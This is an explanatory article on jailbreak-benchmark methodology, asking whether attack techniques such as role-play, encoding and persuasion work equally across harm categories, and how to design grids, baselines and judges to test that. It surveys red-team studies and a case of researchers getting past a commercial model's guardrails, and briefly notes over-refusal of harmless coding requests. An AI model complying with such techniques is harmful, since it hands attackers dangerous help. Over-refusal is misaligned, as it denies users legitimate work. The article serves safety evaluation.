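# Do Attack Technique and Harmful Objective Interact in Breaking AI Safety Guardrails?

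## What it means for technique and objective to be separable

Companies that offer AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to keep them from helping with fraud, weapons, abuse and other harms. A guardrail is anything that makes such a system decline a harmful request. Some guardrails are built into the model through refusal training, in which developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers until it declines similar requests on its own. Others are separate filters around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both kinds for one commercial model. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block the response when they detect harmful cybersecurity work.

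A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past these guardrails. The objective is the harmful thing the attacker wants, and objectives fall into categories such as fraud or weapons. The technique is how the attacker presents the request. They might put it inside a story (role-play), rewrite it in a cipher or an unusual alphabet (encoding), or argue for it (persuasion). Jailbreaks remain a problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested.

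Red teams (testers who play the attacker) often pair each technique on one list with each objective on another. This gives a grid with a row for each technique and a column for each objective category. Each cell shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts whose response a person or another model judges harmful. A careful test also records a baseline, the result for the same request put plainly, because systems sometimes give harmful answers without any technique.

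A grid of eleven attack techniques and eleven categories of harmful objective has 121 cells, more than most readers want to see, so published tests tend to report one average per technique and one per category. Those 22 averages are an adequate summary only if technique and objective are separable, meaning that a technique works about equally well whatever the objective. If a technique's effect depends on the objective, the two interact.

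### Three claims that sound alike

"Techniques and objectives are independent" can mean at least three things, and they commit the speaker to very different amounts.

The weakest sense of separability is free pairing, which means that a tester can combine any technique with any objective. For example, a tester can put a request about either fraud or weapons inside a story. Free pairing concerns only which prompts a tester can write, and leaves open what happens when the tester sends them.

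Equal effect is a much stronger claim. It holds that a technique shifts the success rate by the same amount for every objective, so that each cell is a simple sum:

success rate in a cell = overall average + effect of the technique + effect of the objective

There is no term for the particular pair. This is separability in the strict sense, and the word has that meaning from here on.

Stable ranking lies between free pairing and equal effect. If role-play beats encoding on one objective, it beats encoding on all of them, though the margin may vary. An interaction strong enough to change the ranking is called a crossover. Equal effect guarantees a stable ranking, but free pairing guarantees neither equal effect nor a stable ranking.

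Three invented grids make the difference concrete. In the first there is no interaction.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Encoding | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Role-play leads encoding by 20 points on both fraud and weapons. In the next grid, it leads by 30 points on fraud and 10 on weapons. Technique and objective interact there because the size of the lead depends on the objective, though role-play is still the better technique for both.

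| | Fraud | Weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Encoding | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The last grid has a crossover. Role-play leads by 60 points on fraud, and on weapons it trails by 20.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Encoding | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

All three grids have the same averages. Someone who has only the averages can estimate a cell by adding its row average to its column average and subtracting the overall average. For role-play on fraud, that gives 60 + 60 − 50 = 70%. The estimates are exact in the first grid, off by 5 points in every cell of the second, and off by 20 points in every cell of the third. The averages alone don't show how large the error is.

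Whether two changes are "the same amount" depends on the scale. A rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 45% to 55% are both ten percentage points, but the first multiplies the number of harmful responses by eleven. Statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The gap between two techniques can be equal across objectives in percentage points but not in log-odds, or the reverse. The first grid above has no interaction on either scale, which is rare in real grids.

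Whether technique and objective look separable also depends on whether the grid includes a baseline of plain requests. Suppose that, in the first grid, plain requests had succeeded 10% of the time for fraud and 25% for weapons. Role-play would then add 60 percentage points for fraud and 25 for weapons, while encoding would add 40 and 5. The effect of each technique would depend heavily on the objective. Comparing only the two techniques would not reveal this, because the gap between them is 20 points for both objectives. Adding plain requests as another row of the grid would fix the problem.

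### What MLCommons means by "orthogonal"

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which the industry consortium MLCommons published in October 2026, shows how easily a reader can go from seeing that techniques and objectives can be paired freely to assuming that every pairing is equally effective. The benchmark tested eight open-weight systems, meaning models that anyone can download, chosen by a fixed procedure based mainly on recent download counts. Three had 31 billion parameters or fewer, and five were larger. The test used 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, the consortium's term for categories of objective. These range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and privacy.

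The team implemented twelve attacks, covering eight categories of mechanism, but published results for only eleven because the automated judge could not handle the other one. They sent each request to each system unaltered, as a baseline, and again after an attack had transformed it. Harmful responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, according to a judge whose errors are large. Maple and colleagues call this difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

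The October paper describes hazards and attacks as "complementary and orthogonal" dimensions. The phrase comes from *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026), which sets out the classification of attacks that the benchmark uses. The October paper explains that one attack mechanism targets all the hazards, and that a tester can try several mechanisms on the same hazard. This means only that any mechanism can be paired with any hazard. In experimental statistics, too, "orthogonal" describes factors that a design crosses evenly, and such factors can interact as strongly as any others.

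Maple and colleagues, who created the benchmark, remark that attack effectiveness varies by hazard, and they give this as a reason to choose a benchmark's hazards deliberately. The earlier methodology paper raises the separability question in almost the same words. Among the questions that users of previous benchmarks had trouble answering, it lists whether failures under one hazard category carry over to others when the attack is similar.

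Every attack could be paired with every hazard partly because of sensible choices about which requests and prompts to use. Two reviewers chose the 24 requests in each category from 75 candidates, favouring short, direct ones that would survive transformation by different attacks. MLCommons left out a twelfth category, specialized advice, because a full answer there breaks the rules only if it lacks a disclaimer, and an attacker using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer anyway. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, the team substituted one from a different attack in the same category of mechanism.

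MLCommons then published an overall grade and Resilience Gap for each system, along with averages across all systems by hazard and by attack category. It withheld more detailed results for individual systems, in part because it could not yet give them proper margins of error. No public table breaks the results down by both hazard and attack. Role-play and template attacks drew harmful responses 35.7% of the time, the highest rate of any attack category, and the gaps by hazard ranged from slightly below zero to about 15 points. How role-play fared on privacy or weapons requests is unknown outside the project and its authorized reviewers. Quoting 35.7% as the strength of role-play against privacy safeguards assumes that role-play is equally effective across hazards, which Maple and colleagues never claimed and their averages cannot support.

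### Where practice leans on the assumption

Commercial tools also commonly report averages. In the documentation for its AI Red Teaming Agent, Microsoft defines attack success rate as successful attacks over total attacks and calls it the key metric of a system's risk posture. The tool's report breaks results down by attack complexity or by risk category, and Microsoft (2025) presents the scorecard as a way to help decide whether a system is ready for deployment. The tool also lists every attack with its response, so a determined user could rebuild the grid.

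The documentation of Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing AI agents, addresses the problem more directly. It describes attack success as a "strategy × goal × target interaction" and warns that there is no reliable mapping from risk categories to the attacks that work on them. But it still recommends running several strategies and comparing them in a summary grouped by strategy, which averages over the goals.

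A technique's success rate on one objective can be far from its average across all objectives. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, persuasion succeeded on 7.6% of all requests against Claude Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

Testers also rely on separability when they leave combinations of technique and objective untested, sometimes omitting whole categories of objective. Maple and colleagues point to a public leaderboard that covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats and offensive hacking, but omits hate, self-harm and non-violent crime. A technique's rank on such a leaderboard holds for the omitted categories only if the ranking is stable across categories, and its success rate holds only under the stricter condition of equal effect.

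Some missing cells are less visible because they involve an attack's settings. Many attacks have settings that MLCommons had to fix before the main test. It tried the documented options on about 15 development requests, roughly one per hazard, against three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates across the models. One request per hazard is far too few to tell whether the best setting on average is poor for a particular hazard, such as defamation. If it is, the benchmark understates what an attacker could achieve by tuning the attack to that hazard.

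Other cells stay empty because they are hard to fill. *Talk is (Not) Cheap (2026)*, an audit of what attack benchmarks cover, sorts attacks into a four-by-six matrix by target objective and mechanism. Two cells require the attacker to defeat two layers of defence at once. An attack with a single mechanism is unlikely to do this, though the audit does not rule it out. The audit also says that existing benchmarks miss one valid cell because they test one mechanism at a time. The matrix's objectives are not necessarily harm categories like fraud or weapons, so the comparison with harmful objectives is loose. Still, it shows that a cell can be empty because of how attacks are tested, even if the pairing is not harmless.

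The same assumption arises when a developer repairs a guardrail. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the guardrails of Claude Fable 5 and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers the technique as the Amazon researchers used it. Applying the figure to the same technique used for fraud or weapons assumes, without evidence, that technique and objective are separable.

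Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class. Its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also scores each technique for breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero. Breadth is therefore measured rather than assumed, but a broad technique may still work better on some tasks than on others. It could succeed nine times in ten on one task and twice in ten on every other, and still count as working on all of them.

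### What an evaluator and a training team stand to lose

Separability is attractive because it reduces the amount of testing needed. If each technique has the same effect on every objective, an eleven-by-eleven grid can be described with only 21 numbers: one overall level, ten differences between techniques and ten differences between objectives. An evaluator could test a well-chosen fraction of the 121 cells and calculate the rest. If the assumption fails, the calculated cells are wrong, and more testing of the same cells won't correct them. The dangerous errors are those where the average attack success rate looks tolerable but the rate for one severe objective is much higher.

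Developers defend against some harmful objectives better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that the team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful categories. This gap could exist without an interaction, because every technique might be weaker against biology by the same amount. But the UK AI Security Institute notes that some parts of a guardrail, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. A technique that gets past refusal training but is caught by such a monitor would fail in that category and succeed in others. An evaluator who tested only biology could then certify a technique as harmless even though it works well on fraud.

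Whether technique and objective are separable affects which examples a team needs for refusal training. Each jailbreak example pairs a technique with an objective. If the two are separable, the team can teach the model to recognise role-play using fraud requests, which are easy to write and safe to handle, and expect it to recognise role-play in weapons requests too. If they are not, the model may still fail on held-out combinations, where the technique and the objective each appeared in training but never together. Averages can also mislead the team about which technique to address first. In the crossover grid above, role-play has a higher average success rate than encoding (60% against 40%), but encoding succeeds more often on weapons requests (50% against 30%).

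Covering every combination of technique and objective can cause over-refusal. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and a model trained on too many harmful stories may start to decline harmless ones. A team that does not know which combinations its guardrails handle poorly will cause more over-refusal than necessary.

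## Building a grid that can reveal an interaction

An evaluator usually needs a purpose-built test to find out whether technique and objective interact. The smallest such test has four cells, pairing each of two techniques with each of two objective categories. The evaluator measures the interaction as a difference of differences, such as role-play's lead over encoding on fraud requests minus its lead on weapons requests. In the three invented grids above, this difference was 0, 20 and 80 percentage points. A good design keeps other influences out of the estimate and makes it precise enough to distinguish 20 points from 0.

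### Choosing techniques and categories

An interaction is most likely to appear when the techniques work by different mechanisms and guardrails treat the harm categories differently. A grid that crosses five versions of role-play with five kinds of fraud would be large but unlikely to reveal one. A two-by-two grid that crosses role-play and encoding with fraud and biological weapons would be more informative, because developers often put extra filters around biology. Each row should hold a single technique, and a combination such as role-play with encoding needs its own row.

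Requests in different categories should be about equally specific. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, from the domain's name alone to one specific harm. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers sent them all to five target models.

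When the instructions named only the domain, attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time for psychological harm and 14.6% for physical harm. When they named one specific harm, the psychological rate rose to 22.7% and the physical rate fell to 12.5%, widening the gap from 6 to 10 percentage points. A grid with broad fraud requests and narrow weapons requests would therefore mix the effect of the harm category with the effect of how specific the request is.

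Techniques have the same problem, known as confounding. Attacks in the same experiment succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. But each of the five original sets had examples either in every version or in none, so any other difference between those sets could explain the gap, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. If every role-play prompt in a grid is long and every encoded prompt is short, a difference in their success rates could likewise come from length rather than technique. Testers can reduce this risk by preparing several versions of each technique, though the analysis must then account for variation among those versions.

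### Full and partial crossing

In a full crossing, testers try every technique on every category. An eleven-by-eleven grid then has 121 results, whereas 21 numbers are enough to describe a separable grid of that size. The difference of 100 leaves plenty of room for an interaction to show.

Suppose a tester saves money by trying all eleven techniques on fraud, but only role-play on the other ten categories. That fills 21 cells. A separable grid also has 21 free parameters, so it will fit those cells perfectly whatever the results are, and no interaction can show up. The simplest remedy is to include complete rectangles, in which two techniques are both tested on the same two categories. Each rectangle gives one difference of differences.

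A partial design can also make an interaction look like a difference between models. Suppose the tester wants to compare two models, two techniques and two categories, but has the budget for only four of the eight cells. The tester sends model A role-play fraud prompts and encoded weapons prompts, and sends model B encoded fraud prompts and role-play weapons prompts. Each model, technique and category appears twice, so the plan looks balanced.

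Suppose both models have exactly the success rates shown in the previous section's crossover grid. Model A's two cells have rates of 90% and 50%, an average of 70%, while model B's are both 30%. The tester would conclude that model A is much weaker, although the models are identical. Statisticians call this problem aliasing. The same number reflects both the difference between the models and the interaction between technique and objective, and no analysis can separate them. In this design, the difference between techniques is also aliased with the interaction between objective and model, and the difference between objectives is aliased with the interaction between technique and model.

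Full crossing quickly gets expensive as testers add models, languages and judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommends starting with a small crossed pilot to find which factors account for most of the variation. To test whether technique and objective interact, the pilot should cross them fully and save money elsewhere, for example by testing one model.

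### Plain requests as a row of their own

The grid also needs its row of plain requests, but high success rates in that row can distort the measured interaction. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Sent plainly, these succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, such as adult content. A technique can add at most 20 points to a baseline of 80%, but up to 60 points to a baseline of 40%. This ceiling can create an interaction in percentage points even if the technique weakens the guardrail equally in both categories.

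Some of those baselines were high because the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Reviewers should read the requests before the test and remove the harmless ones. Removing requests afterwards because the model answered them would make the guardrail look better than it is.

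The plain row also needs as many attempts per request as the other rows. Some studies count a technique as successful if any of many attempts works, then compare it with a single plain attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open-weight model, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses highly varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in the earlier study's single-attempt baseline. The best of that study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but retrying alone may explain much of the techniques' apparent benefit.

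Scoring a cell as a success if any of many attempts succeeds can also hide an interaction. If a technique succeeds in 5% of weapons attempts and 20% of fraud attempts, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one success 92% of the time for weapons and almost always for fraud, so the fourfold difference nearly disappears. It is safer to use the same number of attempts in every cell and record the share that succeed.

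### Why requests are the unit of replication

Testers can fill a cell with 60 prompts by writing 60 different fraud requests, writing three and rewording each one 20 times, or sending one request 60 times. These methods support different conclusions. Repeating a request shows how much the model's response varies by chance, and rewording it shows how much the phrasing matters. Testers need different requests to learn whether a result holds for fraud in general.

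Suppose a tester uses 20 rewordings of each of three fraud requests, and the model usually fails to recognise one of the requests as fraud. Most of that request's 20 prompts will then succeed for the same reason. Counting them as independent successes is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for such groups. A group counts as one observation if its results are perfectly correlated, and each result counts separately if they are uncorrelated.

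The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Rewording and repeating those three requests can reveal more about how the model handles them. But a column headed "Fraud" describes fraud requests in general, and for that the sample size is still three. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks conflate different notions of performance. Counting rewordings and repeats as new requests can easily do this, because it confuses performance on three requests with performance on the whole category.

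Published results often leave unclear what is being counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but readers cannot work out from the report what share of those responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users experience. Testers should separately report the number of requests, prompts per request and responses per prompt.

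With a fixed budget, testers should usually add new requests first. Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first, then new wordings. Attack results may vary more between repeats than exam answers do, so testers should check this in a pilot before settling on one attempt per prompt.

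### How strongly results from one prompt go together

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) has the figures to calculate such a correlation. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 363 attack scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. They tested the resulting 726 prompts on four models, and 17 raters scored the 2,904 responses for harm, producing 47,408 ratings.

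Van Doren and Ford then fitted a logistic model to predict whether a rating counted as a successful attack. It adjusted for the target model, the technique and the harm category, among other things, and included a separate log-odds offset for each prompt and each rater. The variance of these offsets was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters.

To turn these variances into a correlation, imagine that each rating reflects a hidden, continuous score, and that the attack counts as successful when the score passes a threshold. Part of the score comes from the prompt and part from the rater, and the rest is noise. In a logistic model the noise always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Two raters judging the same prompt share only the prompt's part, so the correlation between their scores is:

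3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) = 3.67 / 7.39 ≈ 0.50

The same calculation for one rater judging two different prompts gives 0.43 / 7.39, or about 0.06.

The correlation of 0.50 applies on the hidden (latent) scale. The correlation between the yes-or-no results is lower, roughly 0.3 when 30% of attacks succeed. The 0.50 figure also describes ratings that share a prompt, whereas a grid planner needs the correlation between different rewordings of a request, which could be higher or lower. Still, 0.50 is a reasonable value to plan with until a pilot provides a better one.

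### How many requests a cell needs

If four cells each have 60 independent prompts and a success rate of about 30%, the variance of each cell's success rate is about 0.3 × 0.7 / 60, or 0.0035. Variances add even when the rates are subtracted, so the difference of differences has a variance of 4 × 0.0035 = 0.014. Its standard error is the square root of that, 0.118, or about 12 percentage points.

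Now suppose that the 60 prompts in each cell are 20 variants of three requests, and that results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction, which Kaur recommends for red-team tests, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The variance is 10.5 times as large, so the standard error is √10.5 ≈ 3.2 times as large, or about 38 points. The table shows other ways to reach the same total of 60 prompts.

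| Prompts in each cell | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Standard error of the difference of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests, 1 version each | 60 | 12 points |
| 20 requests, 3 versions each | 30 | 17 points |
| 6 requests, 10 versions each | 11 | 28 points |
| 3 requests, 20 versions each | 6 | 38 points |

A cell with three requests provides at most as much information as six independent prompts, however many times the requests are reworded. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the 38 points would fall only to about 31.

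These errors are large compared with the interactions a tester might look for. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. Even with 60 independent prompts per cell, two standard errors is 23 points, so a tester would often miss the 20-point interaction in the earlier example. With three requests per cell, it is 75 points, and the 80-point crossover would only just be distinguishable from no interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 165 independent requests per cell. By the same calculation, the 24 requests per category in the MLCommons benchmark would give a standard error of about 19 points for one model.

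Estimating an average gap between techniques takes far less data than estimating an interaction. In the grid with 60 independent prompts per cell, the standard error of the average gap between role-play and encoding is about 6 points, half that of the difference of differences. A test can therefore be large enough to rank techniques overall but much too small to show whether the ranking changes with the objective.

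Using the same requests for every technique makes the comparison between techniques more precise. Some requests succeed easily whatever the technique, and subtracting one technique's result from the other's cancels out that easiness. In the worst row of the table, if half of the correlation carries over from one technique to the other, using the same three requests for both cuts the standard error from 38 points to about 28. Three requests are still very few, and statistical corrections for grouped data tend to understate the error when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

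### When red-teamers choose their own techniques

Many red-team datasets come from people who were free to attack as they liked. That freedom helps uncover new weaknesses, but it makes techniques hard to compare because people choose a technique to suit the objective.

Suppose role-play and encoding each succeed on 50% of fraud requests and 10% of weapons requests. Red-teamers use role-play on 80 fraud requests and 20 weapons requests, and encoding on 20 fraud requests and 80 weapons requests. Role-play then succeeds 42 times in 100 and encoding 18 times, only because the red-teamers used role-play mostly on fraud requests, where both techniques succeed more often.

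Comparing techniques within each category removes that error, but another remains if red-teamers save their favourite technique for the hardest fraud requests or switch technique after a refusal. Kaur argues that if a red-teamer adjusts each prompt after seeing the last response, a hundred prompts count as one trial, and that a true repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

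The 363 scenarios in Van Doren and Ford's study show both good and bad assignment. Every scenario appears with and without an image, so the two formats are compared on the same scenarios. But the red-teamers chose one technique per scenario, from a list of six, and used it for both versions, so techniques are compared on different scenarios. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), a later bilingual study that reused the scenarios, reports that they chose role-play 127 times, persuasion 62 times and distracting noise 33 times, with the other three techniques in between and seven scenarios labelled "other". There were 167 scenarios about illegal activities, 128 about unethical behaviour and 68 about disinformation.

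Even if the red-teamers had spread their techniques evenly across the categories, only about six scenarios would have combined noise with disinformation. After adjusting for category, Van Doren and Ford estimated a success rate of 28.5% for role-play and 8.7% for noise. But no scenario appears under two techniques, so the difference may arise because red-teamers chose easier scenarios for role-play. Van Doren and Ford also left the interaction term between technique and category out of their statistical model, so they assumed separability and could not test it.

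Differences between objectives can distort a ranking even more. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes a two-hour red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome worked in groups to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The nine tasks included getting the model to reveal a secret word, show bias or give physically harmful information. Each group worked on one of three sets of tasks, so group skill was also confounded with the tasks. The researchers collected 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and labelled the techniques afterwards.

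One task was much easier than the others. Students had to make the model break an arbitrary rule that the organisers had given it, and 48% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14% overall. This raised the average success rate of any technique that students used often on the task. They never tried it with one well-known composite technique, which combines a fictional scenario with instructions that conflict with the model's rules. That technique succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%) and ranked first among composite techniques once Giarrusso and colleagues excluded the easy task.

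Excluding the task was sensible, but the other differences remained. The composite technique had been tried on only four of the remaining eight tasks. For 7 successes in 22 conversations, the 95% interval is about 16% to 53%, even if the conversations were independent, which is doubtful because one student may have contributed several. The extended version of the paper gives a matrix of success rates by technique and task with the count in each cell, so readers can see how little data some of the rates are based on.

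Another difficulty is that most conversations combined several techniques, so one success often counts towards several families. The 185 successes appear 330 times in the table of families. Seven of the students' 110 attempts with no technique succeeded (6.4%), but this would be a fair baseline only if those attempts had covered the same tasks in the same proportions as the others.

### Checking the transformed prompts

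Assigning techniques to requests in advance avoids these problems if the finished prompts match the plan. A story about fraud can turn into a question about preventing fraud, and an encoded request can come out garbled. If this happens more often for some objectives than others, the grid will show an interaction that the guardrail did not cause.

This is a particular risk when a language model writes the attacks, because it may have its own guardrails. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacking model's reasoning mode because the model refused the task with reasoning on. A weapons prompt that comes out milder than the original request is much harder to spot than a refusal.

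A program can decode encoded prompts and compare them with the original requests. For other techniques, someone who has not seen the original request can write down what the prompt asks for, and a second person can compare that description with the original. In Ford and colleagues' bilingual study, a third native speaker similarly checked whether the translated prompts kept their intent. The judge should then compare the response with the original request, so that a helpful answer to a milder question does not count as a successful attack.

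To check that each prompt uses its intended technique, reviewers can label a shuffled sample, including plain requests, without seeing the intended labels. A model may not do this job reliably. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in successful attacks, it found 22% of the correct families, and 26% when given their classification. Newer models may do better, but testers should compare their labels with human labels before relying on them. Testers should also check the final version of each prompt, because software that rewrites an attack after every refusal can drift from the original technique.

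Some prompts will fail these checks, and some responses will be unusable. Feffer and colleagues lost 1,688 of their 22,500 results, or 7.5%, because of faulty responses. Testers should report such losses for each cell, since an overall figure can hide a cell that lost half its prompts. If a request fails under one technique, testers can drop it from every row, including the plain one, so that they still compare all techniques on the same requests. They should also report the results with these requests included, because the hardest requests to transform may differ from the rest of their category.

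## Scoring responses so that cells can be compared

After checking the prompts, testers must decide which responses count as harmful. Even a small grid produces hundreds of responses, so most teams use an automated judge, either a trained classifier or a general language model with written instructions. A judge that makes more mistakes in some cells than in others can create a false interaction or hide a real one. The definition of a successful attack can have the same effect, even when the judge applies it perfectly.

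### What counts as success for each objective

Hate speech does its harm as text, so an attacker succeeds as soon as the model writes it, but instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they are correct and detailed enough to follow. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) therefore warns testers not to assume that one definition of success suits every type of harm.

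Suppose role-play tends to produce menacing stories with little technical detail. An attacker can take a hateful speech from such a story and publish it, but cannot build a weapon from one. Scoring only whether the model complied would show role-play to be equally effective for hate and weapons, while scoring whether the attacker got something usable would show an interaction. Both results can be correct because they measure different things, so testers should choose what to measure before they see the results.

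The MLCommons benchmark gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization is 0 if the response refuses or condemns the harmful behaviour, 1 if it describes the behaviour neutrally, and 2 if it endorses the behaviour or carries out the request as if it were routine. Enablement is 0 if the response gives no help, 1 if it gives background or common knowledge, and 2 if it gives specific information that someone could act on. In nine of the eleven categories, a response violates the standard if either score is 2, so detailed instructions count as a violation even if they follow a stern warning. In the other two categories, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

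For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the standard treats the content itself as the harm, so complete, reusable text can score 2 for enablement even if it contains no instructions.

These rules are sensible, but they can create an interaction in the grid. A technique that gets models to endorse harmful behaviour without giving usable help could succeed in nine categories but would always fail on privacy and sexual content. Similarly, a story that describes a crime neutrally can score 1 for legitimization, but the standard makes no exception for stories about child sexual exploitation, so an equally neutral story on that subject may score higher. Role-play could then look unusually strong in that category because of the scoring rule. Testers who keep both scores for every response can check whether a rule like this explains an interaction.

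The separate scores are harder to assign than the final verdict. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement.

### Refusals, misunderstandings and useless answers

An attack can fail because the model refuses, misunderstands the request, or complies with an answer too poor to use. Only a refusal shows the guardrail working. A judge that mistakes one of the other failures for success will overrate techniques that tend to fail that way.

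Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The other two methods used a trained classifier and a language model following StrongREJECT, published instructions for rating whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

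One attack translated requests into languages rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT judge. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The StrongREJECT judge was not simply stricter than the classifier, since it gave a role-play attack a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier gave 0%, and persuasion 52.7% where the classifier gave 6.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked either method against human labels, and the model acting as the StrongREJECT judge had also written the persuasion prompts. Their figures therefore don't establish which method is correct.

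Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, tried to make judging more concrete by writing a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the things and actions a useful answer would have to include. A response's score is the share of the checklist it covers. They also used a language model to pick out several kinds of failed response, then counted how often each judge wrongly scored them as successes. In the HarmBench and StrongREJECT rows below, the judge is a language model following those benchmarks' instructions.

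| Judge | Garbled text | Misunderstood request | Request merely reworded | General advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 74% | 73% | 88% | 36% |
| HarmBench | 36% | 22% | 64% | 13% |
| StrongREJECT | 11% | 39% | 17% | 25% |
| GuidedBench checklist | 4% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Keyword matching does badly on all four kinds of failure. HarmBench and StrongREJECT have different weaknesses, so a technique that causes misunderstandings will look better under StrongREJECT, and one that makes the model repeat the request will look better under HarmBench. If a technique causes misunderstandings mainly on technical requests, either judge could report an interaction, though of different sizes. (A few of these failed responses did contain some harmful information, so not every flag was a mistake.)

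The judge's verdict can also depend on which prompt it is given alongside the response. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, reports a test of the HarmBench judge on saved responses to one attack. The verdicts changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether the judge was given the original request or the transformed prompt. This is another reason to give it the original request in every cell.

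### How judge error becomes an interaction

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an observed attack success rate estimates a true rate, which depends on a population of requests, a set of attack conditions and a criterion for success. Comparing two observed rates makes sense only if the true rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

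Comparisons between harm categories are often not meaningful because the requests in one category may be much harder than those in another, and nobody has checked. A test for interaction is less affected by this problem because it compares techniques on the same requests within each category. But it then compares the differences between techniques across categories, so success still has to mean something similar in each.

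Measurement validity depends on the judge's errors. Let α be the true share of harmful responses in a cell. The observed rate is then, on average:

observed rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − α)

A judge with high overall accuracy can still make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system with a false-alarm rate of 16%, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% from the second with a false-alarm rate of 30%, the measured rate is 60%.

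The MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. With those rates, the formula becomes:

observed rate = 0.836α + 0.379(1 − α) = 0.379 + 0.457α

If the same error rates held in every cell, we would expect every observed rate to be at least 37.9%, even for a model that never gave a harmful response. Yet every rate the benchmark published by hazard or attack category is lower. The rate was 1.56% (3 of 192 responses) for plain requests about violent crime and 35.7% for role-play, the most successful attack category.

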